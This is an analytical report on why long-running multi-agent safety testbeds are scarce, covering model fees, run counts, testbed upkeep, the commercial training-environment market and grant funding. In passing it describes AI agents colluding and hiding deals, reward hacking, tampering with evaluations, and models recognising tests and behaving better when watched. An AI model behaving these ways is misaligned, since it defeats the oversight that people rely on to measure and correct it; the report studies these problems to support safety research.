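For researchers to experiment repeatedly on a simulated firm, someone has to design it, work out how to recognise misconduct in it, pay for the runs and keep it working as models change. A short experiment on collusion can cost about $2,000 in model fees. A 15-day study large enough to rule out rare failures would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and using AI agents to write code cheaply would not reduce those fees.

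### Tasks and human baselines

METR's time-horizon suite has the best-documented costs. The original study used about 170 tasks. One of its main authors writes that METR did only as much work as a sufficiently robust result required, because building the tasks and timing people on them were both "super expensive". According to a reply to the blog post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, the human baselines, which are still incomplete, have taken several researcher-years.

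The cost of a human baseline grows with the length of the task. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. At that rate, timing one person would cost at least $1,000 for a 20-hour task and $8,000 for a 160-hour task. Newsroom America reports that the length of tasks leading models can complete doubles about every four months. If that continued, an evaluator who wanted tasks at the limit of models' ability would need to move from 20-hour to 160-hour tasks within a year. Failed attempts add to the cost, since METR leaves them out of its time estimates. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, because many would have to quit their jobs.

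A safety testbed can avoid much of this expense. Timing people on a task shows how difficult it is, but a researcher who studies drift mainly needs to know whether the agent broke its instructions, and whether it did so more often in one condition than in another. A human comparison would still be informative, since ten people running the simulated firm for 15 working days would show how often an ordinary team departs from its refund policy. At $50 an hour, that would cost $60,000 and provide a single observation.

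### Ground truth and checks on the judge

Finding the ground truth in a small environment can take very little computation. In *Colosseum*, each agent makes a single choice, so a computer can often find the best joint result by trying every combination. Six agents with seven options each would have 117,649 combinations, which a laptop could check in moments. The software can also calculate each agent's regret without calling the model again. *Colosseum*'s experiments cost about $2,000 in total, mostly for the models' input text.

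This method doesn't work for long runs. Suppose a researcher wants to know what an agent lost by making a bad deal on day 3 of a 15-day simulation. The other agents would have reacted to a better deal, so the researcher would have to run the remaining 12 days again. Doing this for one decision by each of ten agents would take ten extra partial runs, and more to average out chance. *Colosseum* leaves the problem to future work and suggests approximating such reruns or predicting their outcomes. Regret is hard to measure over time, which is probably one reason the most precise collusion tests are so short.

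A ledger is cheaper, but it can only settle narrower questions, such as whether a refund broke the policy. Other questions require an LLM judge and people to check its work. In Emergence World, the judge screened 70,489 actions, and the researchers checked the 81 it flagged for deception. Checking for cases it missed would take longer. At ten seconds per action, one person would need about 196 hours to read the whole log. Reading a random sample of 300 unflagged actions would take under an hour, but even if that sample contained no deception, the rest of the log could still contain up to about 700 missed cases.

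### A budget for a 15-day study

The model fees for a study are:

cost = runs × agents × steps per agent × tokens per step × price per token

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of new input and $40 per million tokens of output (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Text that the model has recently processed can be cached and read again for $0.20 per million tokens (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*).

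Suppose ten agents each take 3,000 steps in 15 days. This is within the range of the agent Kade in Emergence World. The token counts below are assumptions, and real agents vary widely.

| Tokens per step | Price per million | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 27,000 cached input | $0.20 | $0.0054 |
| 3,000 new input | $8 | $0.0240 |
| 1,000 output | $40 | $0.0400 |
| Total | | $0.0694 |

Ten agents taking 3,000 steps make 30,000 steps, so one run costs about $2,080. This leaves out the judge, the servers and any surcharge for storing text in the cache. The result depends heavily on two of the assumptions:

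| Assumption | One run | 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $2,080 | $625,000 |
| No caching | $8,400 | $2.5 million |
| 10,000 output tokens per step | $12,900 | $3.9 million |

Agents that reason at length could easily reach the last row, since those in Vending-Bench average at least 10,000 output tokens per message.

Caching can also fail in a long simulation. Franzen's price table lists caches that last for five minutes or an hour. If the simulated clock runs at normal speed, an agent that takes 3,000 steps in 15 days acts about every seven minutes, so the shorter cache would usually expire between steps. The discount applies only to unchanged text at the start of the prompt, so the harness loses part of the discount whenever it summarises the agent's history.

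Prices are falling. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable* page listed the earlier Fable 5 at $10 for input and $50 for output, with a 90% discount for cached text. At those prices, the same run would have cost $3,210, so it became 35% cheaper in five months. Costs fell more for agents with longer histories. In *Two Meters*, paddo (2026) priced ten days of coding sessions with Fable 5 and found that cached text made up about two thirds of the cost. Anthropic has since cut the price of cached text by 80%. Researchers can also use a weaker model such as Opus, which costs half as much as Fable, but the results are weaker evidence about the most capable model.

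Ordinary agent benchmarks cost far less per attempt. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 attempts on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800. One run of the 15-day study would cost about as much as 1,100 of Kapoor and colleagues' attempts.

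Even at those prices, agent evaluations are expensive enough that researchers leave many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark untested. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that only 9 of the 54 models in a later version of the leaderboard's data had results on every benchmark. A researcher who wanted to try several models and harnesses in a 15-day world would have to leave out far more combinations.

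### How many runs a safety claim needs

Researchers can show that a failure happens with a few runs, but they need many more to show that it is rare. The calculation for the customer agent's one-day runs also works for 15-day runs. The table shows how many runs without a failure researchers need to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below each limit, and what those runs would cost in fees at the cheapest estimate above.

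| Limit on the failure rate per run | Clean runs needed | Simulated days | Model fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 435 | $60,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 885 | $123,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 4,485 | $623,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 44,925 | $6.2 million |

The 1% limit requires about 300 runs, or 4,500 run-days. A single failure raises that to about 475 runs, and two raise it to about 630. Putting ten agents in each run doesn't reduce these numbers, because each group counts as one observation.

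Time may be as much of an obstacle as money. If the simulation runs at normal speed, each run takes 15 days, so 300 runs would take 225 days if researchers ran 20 at a time, or 15 days if they ran all 300 in parallel. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only two months after Fable 5.1, so a 225-day study would probably describe a model that most users had already replaced. Kapoor and colleagues' harness spread shorter evaluations across hundreds of virtual machines, which cut the time from weeks to hours.

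Researchers who want to know what causes a common failure need far fewer runs. Suppose a private channel raises the share of runs with collusion from 5% to 50%. Twenty runs with the channel and 20 without it would usually reveal the difference, at a cost of about $83,000. Researchers could spend less by starting many short tests from saved points in a few long runs. High running costs therefore mainly prevent researchers from showing that a failure is rare. They don't explain as well why there are so few long experiments on what causes failures.

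### Why testbeds wear out

A finished testbed needs continuing repair. When METR updated its suite in January 2026, ten months after the original study, it removed 15 tasks and revised 53, a total equal to 40% of the original 170. It made these changes usually because a task's description was confusing, its scoring had errors, or it was open to reward hacking. Such faults matter more in a safety test, because a confusing instruction can make an honest agent appear to have drifted.

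Old results also become hard to compare with new ones. METR recalculated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Companies had withdrawn some of the others, and some very old ones would have needed major changes to the harness. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic will keep Fable 5.2 available until at least 9 November 2027. After that, researchers may be unable to repeat studies that used it. Researchers can avoid this problem by using models with downloadable weights and keeping a copy.

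The software around the model changes too. In the same update, METR replaced Vivaria, its own program for running evaluations, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated horizon was 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect. Both figures are very uncertain, so the gap could be chance, but METR found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria. Anyone who upgrades a testbed's software therefore has to rerun some old models to learn whether a new result comes from the model or the upgrade.

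Sharing a testbed can shorten its useful life, because published tasks may end up in new models' training data. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. METR (2026) found that leaving them out made little difference to most models' time horizons but cut Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. METR thinks the model's high scores on the public tasks are legitimate, so this isn't clear evidence of a leak. But METR could make the comparison only because it had kept most of its tasks private. A public testbed can generate a new problem for each run, as *Colosseum* does, but models may still recognise the type of situation. Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details of the Vending-Bench paper while running the simulated shop.

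A model that recognises a test can hide the behaviour that researchers want to measure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them, and that they can and do behave better as a result. METR is considering highly realistic simulations as a remedy but doesn't know whether they are feasible. Realism would also take more design work, because customers in the testbed would need believable histories, and websites would need working links. Designers would have to keep adding detail as models get better at spotting tests.

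Finally, models can become too capable for the tasks to measure. METR increased its number of long tasks from 14 to 31 in the January update, but in its report on the period to February it already described the suite as "nearly saturated". Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14 and a half hours to eight or 20. MirrorCode, a set of longer coding tasks that METR made with the research group Epoch AI, seems to have become partly saturated while they were still developing it.

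Saturation is less of a threat to tests of propensity. A coding task stops being useful when every model can solve it, but a model that finds its work easy can still choose whether to collude, and may be better at colluding. Propensity tests do stop being useful when every model passes. The trading experiment on goal drift, for example, could no longer distinguish between models that did as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Perfect scores could mean that models have become safer, that the temptation is too weak, or that the models recognise the test. Researchers would have to vary the test to find out which.

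### What reuse saves

*Colosseum* took relatively little work to build, partly because it uses Terrarium, an existing framework for groups of agents. Terrarium lets researchers change who can talk to whom, which tools agents have and how they take turns, and it records their messages. The *Colosseum* team added two environments, the collusion measures and the judge, and took a third environment, for scheduling meetings, from earlier work. But all six of Terrarium's authors also worked on *Colosseum*, so it shows how much work a team can save by building on its own software, and is weaker evidence that other teams could do so as easily.

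Ren and colleagues avoided similar work by building their fraud benchmark on OASIS. They could concentrate on the fraudsters, the scams and the measures of harm instead of first building a platform where users could post and exchange private messages.

Shared frameworks such as Inspect save less work on each project, but many more projects use them. The METR author credits Inspect with making benchmarks easier to build and run. With a shared framework, researchers don't each have to write software that starts the agents and records what they do, and they can more easily run one another's tests. Kapoor and colleagues report that their standard harness also eliminated common bugs.

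Researchers can also reuse tasks for a new purpose. METR wanted to know whether one model could catch another doing something it shouldn't. It gave agents coding tasks from its existing suite along with a side task, and a monitor model looked for signs of the side task. Because METR already had the coding tasks, it had to design only the side tasks and the monitoring.

Logs may be the cheapest thing to share. Kapoor and colleagues published all of theirs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* used results from the leaderboard to study how evaluations work, without paying for those runs again. A second team can't learn from logs what would have happened under different conditions, but it could use them to test a new judge or look for a failure the first team had not considered.

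Researchers who reuse a testbed still need to validate new measurements. A framework that records every message doesn't show which messages are collusive, and a judge that people have checked on office chat may fail on price negotiations. The testbed's original limits also remain. Somebody who extended *Colosseum*'s one-choice tasks to a month of work would still need to work out how to measure regret over time.

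### Whether AI can build the testbeds

AI agents now write software so well that the code for a testbed may soon cost very little. In a June progress report, METR (2026) says that agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to verify. Much of a simulated firm is easy to verify, since a programmer can check whether a refund reduces the bank balance and whether a reset restores the deleted files.

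The choice of what to test is harder to verify. According to the same report, agents are significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what adversaries will do. Designers of a collusion test need these skills because they have to imagine how two capable agents would hide a deal and then make sure the environment would record it.

A more direct test comes from METR's November update, for which Kinniment and colleagues had models design evaluations. METR's staff reportedly found none of the evaluations useful. But the best models had improved quickly over the previous year on tasks that need judgement, so the finding may not hold for long.

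The finding also concerns models that designed evaluations themselves, so it provides little evidence about how well an agent can build an environment that a person has specified in detail. A researcher could decide what the simulated firm's reviewer would gain by skipping tests and which records would reveal that the tests were skipped, then have an agent write the rest. This seems the most promising use of AI at present, although people would still need to check for mistakes that make the harmful option impossible or too obvious.

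AI may also reduce the cost of human baselines. The reply that described the researcher-years of work mentions calibrating AI judges to estimate how long tasks would take people, which could remove the need to time people. But when models build and score tests for other models, errors that both share can go unnoticed. METR has begun to study whether AI systems can tamper with evaluations, and a model that wrote the environment would have more opportunities to tamper than one that was only tested in it.

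A coding agent that worked for free would leave most of the other costs in place. If programming made up half the cost of a testbed, the agent would halve the total, but researchers would still have to pay $625,000 for 300 runs, and people would still have to check the judge. Coding agents could even make validation the main bottleneck, because a team could build ten simulated firms in the time it takes to establish that one measures what it should.

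## Who pays for testbeds and who gets credit

A team that builds a testbed bears these costs itself, while much of the benefit goes to other researchers. AI companies spend heavily on similar environments, but mainly to make agents more capable, and they keep most of them private. In 2026, funders began to offer money for shared safety testbeds, usually for a year or two at a time. Incentives probably explain only part of the scarcity, because agents have only recently become able to do long tasks.

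### Why everyone waits for someone else to build

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and the provider can't easily keep anyone out. A testbed that anyone can download nearly fits this definition. People tend to provide too little of a public good, because each would rather use one that somebody else has paid for.

Suppose the simulated software firm would cost $600,000 to build, and ten research teams would each get $150,000 worth of use from it. Together they would gain $1.5 million, so it is well worth building. But a team that built it alone would lose $450,000 unless it received some other reward, such as reputation or future grants. If C is the cost, n the number of teams, v the value to each team and r the builder's extra reward, then:

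worth building for the field: nv > C

worth building for one team: v + r > C

Upkeep creates the same problem every year. Suppose repairs cost $100,000 a year and are worth $20,000 to each of the ten teams. The field would gain a net $100,000 a year, but the builder would need an extra reward of more than $80,000 a year to justify the work. By then the builder has probably published the findings it built the testbed for.

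Other researchers do gain from reuse, as the two teams that analysed Kapoor and colleagues' logs did. But v can be much larger for the builder than for anyone else, as it probably was with the framework behind *Colosseum*. A team that plans many experiments may therefore have enough reason to build a testbed, but not to write instructions for other users or answer their questions.

### Credit for findings and credit for upkeep

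The evidence that researchers get little credit for upkeep is indirect, and most of it concerns datasets. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners and concluded that data is the most undervalued part of AI. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, opened a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021, so a team can now publish a paper about the testbed itself. But researchers get that credit for releasing a testbed, and maintaining it for years afterward rarely leads to another paper.

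*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch et al., 2021) found that researchers working on a given task were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets. The makers of those datasets get a great deal of credit, but a team can't know in advance whether its testbed will be widely used.

Building a testbed for a single finding also affects its design. The original tasks in METR's time-horizon study were enough to establish the long-run trend but too few for some secondary analyses, according to one of its main authors. The suite later ran short of tasks longer than two hours. Designing the tasks around one paper was sensible, but it left less for researchers with other questions to use.

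METR did go back and expand the suite, with good reason. It publishes a time horizon for each important new model, so every repair supports results that many people will read. No published figure for collusion or drift is as well known, so an evaluator who maintained a test of either would get less attention for the same work. AI companies' system cards add to the imbalance, since nearly all the tests they publish examine agents one at a time.

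Academics also have little money for long projects. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) describes a fairly typical award of $412,500 over two years to make agents safer. Adams (2025) reports in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* that an earlier $10 million safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, supported 27 projects. That is an average of about $370,000 each.

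Students have much less money. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, but no tuition or living stipend. A student who spent the full $7,000 on computing could pay for about three runs of the 15-day study.

### The market for training environments

Companies that build environments for training agents have far more money. In these environments, a model attempts a task, such as filing an expense report in a copy of office software. A grader, usually a program or another model, scores each attempt. The developer then adjusts the model to make it more likely to repeat what scored well.

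For a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers about this market. Most said a task costs $200 to $2,000. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, but one interviewee said a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack costs about $300,000. Contracts often reach six or seven figures a quarter.

Investors have noticed. The table shows money that some of these companies raised in 2026.

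| Company | What it builds | Raised |
|---|---|---|
| Patronus AI | Simulations for stress-testing agents | $50 million |
| Deeptune | Simulated workplaces | $43 million |
| Bespoke Labs | Environments for training and testing agents | $40 million |
| Halluminate | Simulated financial work | $30 million |
| Plato | Simulated office jobs | $16 million |

The figures come from *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026), *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) and *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026). They total $179 million, about 18 times the size of the largest grant programme for multi-agent safety testbeds announced this year, and that programme also covers other research. Another seller, Fleet, has reached a valuation of $750 million (Palazzolo, *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training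 Data*).

Actual spending by AI developers is less certain. Barber and Denain cite a press report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions a year and that developers' spending would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even if Anthropic was spending $90 million, fivefold growth would bring it to $450 million, less than half of $1 billion. Wing VC has invested in Bespoke Labs, so it has no obvious motive to make the market look small. The $1 billion figure was probably an ambition or covered a much broader category of spending.

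Companies in this market also compete for the people who could build safety testbeds. Halluminate has nine employees and, according to its chief executive, annualised revenue in the mid-eight figures. At $50 million, that would be more than $5 million per employee, though some of the money presumably goes to the finance professionals who write and review tasks. By comparison, the Waterloo grant provides about $206,000 a year for a whole project.

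### Why the money goes to capability

An environment that can score an agent automatically can also train one. In the simulated firm, a program could score each refund by comparing it with the policy. Researchers could use the score to measure drift, and a developer could use it to reward a model for following the policy. The METR author makes the same point about tests of ability, arguing that a gradable task will overstate the models' ability unless it is more realistic than the developers' own training environments, and that such tasks are hard to build.

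There is more money in building environments for training than for testing. An employee of one start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. This is one person's impression, but higher demand for training environments is plausible because a developer can use thousands of training tasks and needs only a few good tests. Customers also want agents that finish the work, so most graders check whether they did.

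Training on a safety score can also make the score misleading. If the program checks cash refunds but not store credits, an agent could learn to get a perfect score by giving improper store credits instead of improper refunds. A developer who trains on the refund check therefore needs a different test to find out whether the agent's conduct improved.

Long group simulations are also a poor fit for today's training methods. Barber and Denain quote an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each training task. At public prices, that would pay for roughly one run of the 15-day study, but interviewees wanted tasks that the model completes at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Developers pay less than public prices to run their own models, and demand for longer tasks is growing, but sellers currently have more to gain from a hundred one-hour tasks than from one two-week simulation.

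Prices also discourage sharing. Two founders said that an exclusive sale brings in four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. The market has few large buyers, and Halluminate counts four of the top five American developers of closed models as customers. Selling an environment exclusively to one of these developers can earn as much as selling it to all five. Developers have also begun to build more environments in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

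Some commercial environments test things that matter for safety. Stanciuc reports that Plato checks how an agent reached its result, including whether it followed the rules. In August, Halluminate tested seven models on 88 tasks from a simulated company acquisition, and the best averaged 51%. One task involved 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes. As the terms changed, the agent had to find the latest instructions while preserving provisions meant to stay the same. Across the benchmark, agents left out required changes or relied on outdated information, much as a person's intent can be lost along a chain of delegation. Halluminate's business is turning such failures into training environments, so developers may fix them without outsiders learning how common they were.

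Commercial environments lose their value quickly, which could help safety researchers. Halluminate's chief executive estimates that they must double in complexity every six to eight months to keep challenging the best models. Easy tasks can still test how models behave, so a funder could buy retired environments, perhaps cheaply, and pay researchers to add other agents, private channels and better records. The researchers would also need to change the details, because models that had trained in the originals might recognise them. Some environments may not be worth buying. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many AI-written copies of websites are too buggy to be useful.

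AI companies could also release safety environments. They have good reason to build them, because customers would blame a company whose agent deleted backups. OpenAI has made private tests from its own incidents. Companies have less reason to study how their agents interact with another company's, because both companies would benefit from the work and each could blame the other for a failure.

### The $10 million call

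On 11 June 2026, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tried to fill this gap by offering up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety, with support from Google's charitable arm, Google.org. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* makes the public-good argument that markets will address some of the problems but others will "fall through the gaps".

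Schmidt Sciences' research agenda, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, describes experiments as "bottlenecked" by the need for realistic and reproducible testbeds. Testbeds are the first of its four priorities, followed by the science of agent networks, the infrastructure agents use to deal with one another, and oversight. The funders want testbeds in which populations of leading models interact over extended periods, with realistic tools, memory and economic limits. They also want builders to work out when people should trust conclusions from a simulation, and they welcome shared software for logging what many agents do.

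The funders exclude toy systems, commercial products and research on the safety of single agents. They focus on agents that belong to different people or organisations, so the simulated software firm would fit poorly unless its customers and suppliers had their own agents. A study of one customer agent drifting from its refund policy would be out of scope. The call could therefore help research on collusion much more than research on drift.

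The awards are large for academic work but small for building environments. The lower tier provides up to $300,000, about the price of one high-quality copy of Slack. A team that won $1 million in the upper tier could spend $300,000 on the copy and the permitted $100,000 on university overheads, leaving $600,000. That would not quite cover 300 runs of the 15-day study, even at the lowest estimate, and would leave nothing for salaries. A team that reused open software and studied common failures could spend much less.

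The funders expected to announce the winners in autumn 2026, but they don't appear to have published a list by early December, so it is too soon to know how much of the money will go to testbeds. If the awards averaged $370,000, as in the earlier Schmidt Sciences programme, the call would support about 27 projects. Six or seven of those would be for testbeds if the projects were split evenly between the priorities.

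### Whether the grants cover upkeep

Teams can afford upkeep during an award but may not be able to afterwards. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's page for the same call, sets out the terms. Projects last one to two years, and previous Schmidt Sciences grantees have spent their funding on software engineers and cloud computing, both of which a testbed needs for repairs. But Schmidt Sciences funds multi-year projects through one-year gifts and does not guarantee the later ones. A team with only one year of guaranteed funding may find it hard to promise outside users a working testbed for two years.

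The funders recognise the difficulty, since their selection criteria include whether an "incentive failure" keeps companies from solving the problem. But none of the criteria concerns who will maintain the results after the award ends. METR's first large revision of its task suite came after ten months, which even a one-year award would cover. A similar revision two years later would come after every award in the call had ended.

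A shared foundation could take over some of this work. EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026) reports that two such projects joined a foundation of this kind in October. Hugging Face contributed OpenEnv, which gives agents a standard way to interact with training environments, and Alibaba contributed OpenSandbox, which runs agents' tasks in isolation. The foundation says that no single vendor controls its projects. This could keep the shared software maintained if one company stops supporting it, but someone would still have to repair each environment's customers, records and scoring. For example, OpenEnv would not spare a researcher who used it for the simulated firm from having to find out why an honest refund had counted as a violation.

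### Scaling Trust

ARIA has gone further in paying for upkeep. Its £49.8 million Scaling Trust programme aims to help agents deal securely with others they have no reason to trust. The programme centres on the Arena, a setting for open competitions between agents. In its *Request for Proposal* (2026), ARIA sought a partner to "build and maintain" the Arena and set aside about £10 million over three years, more than the whole June call. The first contract lasts 12 months, with options to extend it. ARIA's starting position is that the partner must release all new code as open source, and ARIA can add new challenges or retire old ones every quarter.

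According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, the agency is building the Arena with BT6, Amodo Design and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench. It will be a physical space in the UK where agents run organisations in a small economy, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, while red teams will earn rewards for exposing weaknesses. ARIA planned to launch the Arena in October 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027.

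ARIA plans to score agents on both how well they complete their tasks and how well they keep to their security rules, an approach that would suit any safety testbed. It plans to measure both because an agent that never deals with anyone can't leak anything, but it is useless. Red teams should also find weaknesses that the designers would not have thought of.

A competition is less useful for finding causes or measuring how often failures occur. Teams will choose their own agents and keep changing them to win, so a fall in data leaks could come from better models, better instructions or weaker attacks. Researchers also can't run 300 identical copies of a physical economy. ARIA plans benchmarks that anyone can download and run, but these don't require live interaction with other agents. The parts of the Arena that outsiders can repeat most easily may therefore reveal the least about how groups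 of agents behave. ARIA could partly address these problems by releasing a software copy of the economy in which researchers could fix the agents and change one condition at a time.

Scaling Trust's other awards are mostly for tools that make agents' dealings more secure. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven tooling projects and describes two teams working on theory. None of the tooling projects appears from its description to be a long-running testbed for collusion or drift, though one, ProtoSage and ProtoBench, will evaluate how well agents audit cryptographic protocols. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), which is working on ways for agents to prove their claims, announced a £2.4 million grant in November. For these parts of the programme, ARIA (2026) offered £100,000 to £3 million for three to 18 months, with possible renewal.

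### Other explanations for the scarcity

Perhaps researchers had little reason to build long tests until agents could do long tasks. The METR author reports that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original study. Even then, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was only 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20. In 2024, agents would mostly have gotten stuck in a month-long simulation of a software firm. The number of new environments in 2026, including *ORBIT* and Emergence World, is what we would expect if builders had been waiting for better agents.

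Weak agents explain the lack of long tests better than they explain the other gaps. Smallville ran 25 agents together in 2023, so groups of agents were possible early on. A chain of 20 handoffs may take less than an hour, yet nobody appears to have measured how chain length alone affects whether a user's limits are preserved. Weak agents can't explain that omission, or why builders stop maintaining an environment after they publish it.

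Another possible explanation is that researchers have been right to study single agents first. Google DeepMind writes that it has spent the past decade making individual models more capable, helpful and safe. A researcher who can't yet make one agent follow a refund policy may see little point in studying ten, and an agent that reliably refused to deceive anyone would be unlikely to collude well. But a group can fail even when each member looks safe alone. And if researchers had simply put single agents first, we would expect plenty of tests for single-agent problems. Li and colleagues found no benchmark for one such problem, whether an agent loses its safety instructions when the harness condenses its history. A focus on single agents may explain the shortage of collusion tests, but it doesn't explain why this benchmark is missing.

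Researchers may also doubt that simulations predict what agents do in real work. This is the most serious rival explanation, because if they are right, better funding would produce testbeds with misleading results. Models can recognise tests and behave better in them. But OpenAI found that improvement on tests built from real incidents carried over to real use, and developers would hardly pay so much for simulated offices if nothing agents learned there carried over to real ones. The spending is better evidence that skills carry over than that conduct does, because an agent that recognises a simulated office may have a reason to hide a deal with a colleague but has little reason to do its accounts worse.

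High costs are consistent with all these explanations. Companies in the training market build detailed simulated workplaces when a customer will pay, so technical difficulty can't be the main barrier to building them. But that doesn't mean anyone knows how to validate a measure of collusion in one.

### Evidence that would tell them apart

The explanations lead to different predictions about the next two years.

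| Main cause | What we should see by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Poor incentives | Teams keep releasing testbeds, but few repair them after the paper or the grant unless somebody pays |
| Agents could not do long work | Long testbeds multiply quickly, including those without special grants, and outside teams adopt them |
| Single-agent work comes first | Free, well-maintained multi-agent testbeds attract few users, while tests of single agents spread |
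| Simulations predict poorly | Researchers find little match with live use and turn to monitoring and replays |

Tracking repairs and outside use would be more informative than counting new testbeds, because better agents and new grants should both raise the count. Somebody could list the testbeds released in 2026 and check two years later which still run with current models and how many teams have used them without help from an original author.

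The funders could publish how many applications they received under each priority and how many strong ones they had to reject. If they rejected many good testbed proposals, that would suggest money was the main obstacle. If they received few, that would suggest researchers had other priorities, or that awards of one or two years were too short to attract them. A survey of people who considered applying could help separate those two reasons.

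Researchers could test whether simulations predict how agents behave in live use by running the same five or ten agents in a simulated firm and in closely monitored real work, then ranking them in each setting by how often they broke the rules. If the two rankings agreed, doubts about realism would be a poor reason not to build simulated testbeds. A company would have to provide the live records, and the rankings would mean little if there were too few violations to compare the agents.

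Funding upkeep by lottery would test the incentive argument most directly. A funder could randomly choose five of ten promising testbeds to receive $100,000 a year each for repairs and user support. Over two years this would cost $1 million, the same as one of the largest awards in the June call. If all five funded testbeds and none of the others had outside users at the end, the probability of such an exact match by chance would be 1 in 252. If hardly any of the ten had outside users, that would show that money for upkeep is not enough, and the funder could ask the teams that had tried the testbeds why they stopped.
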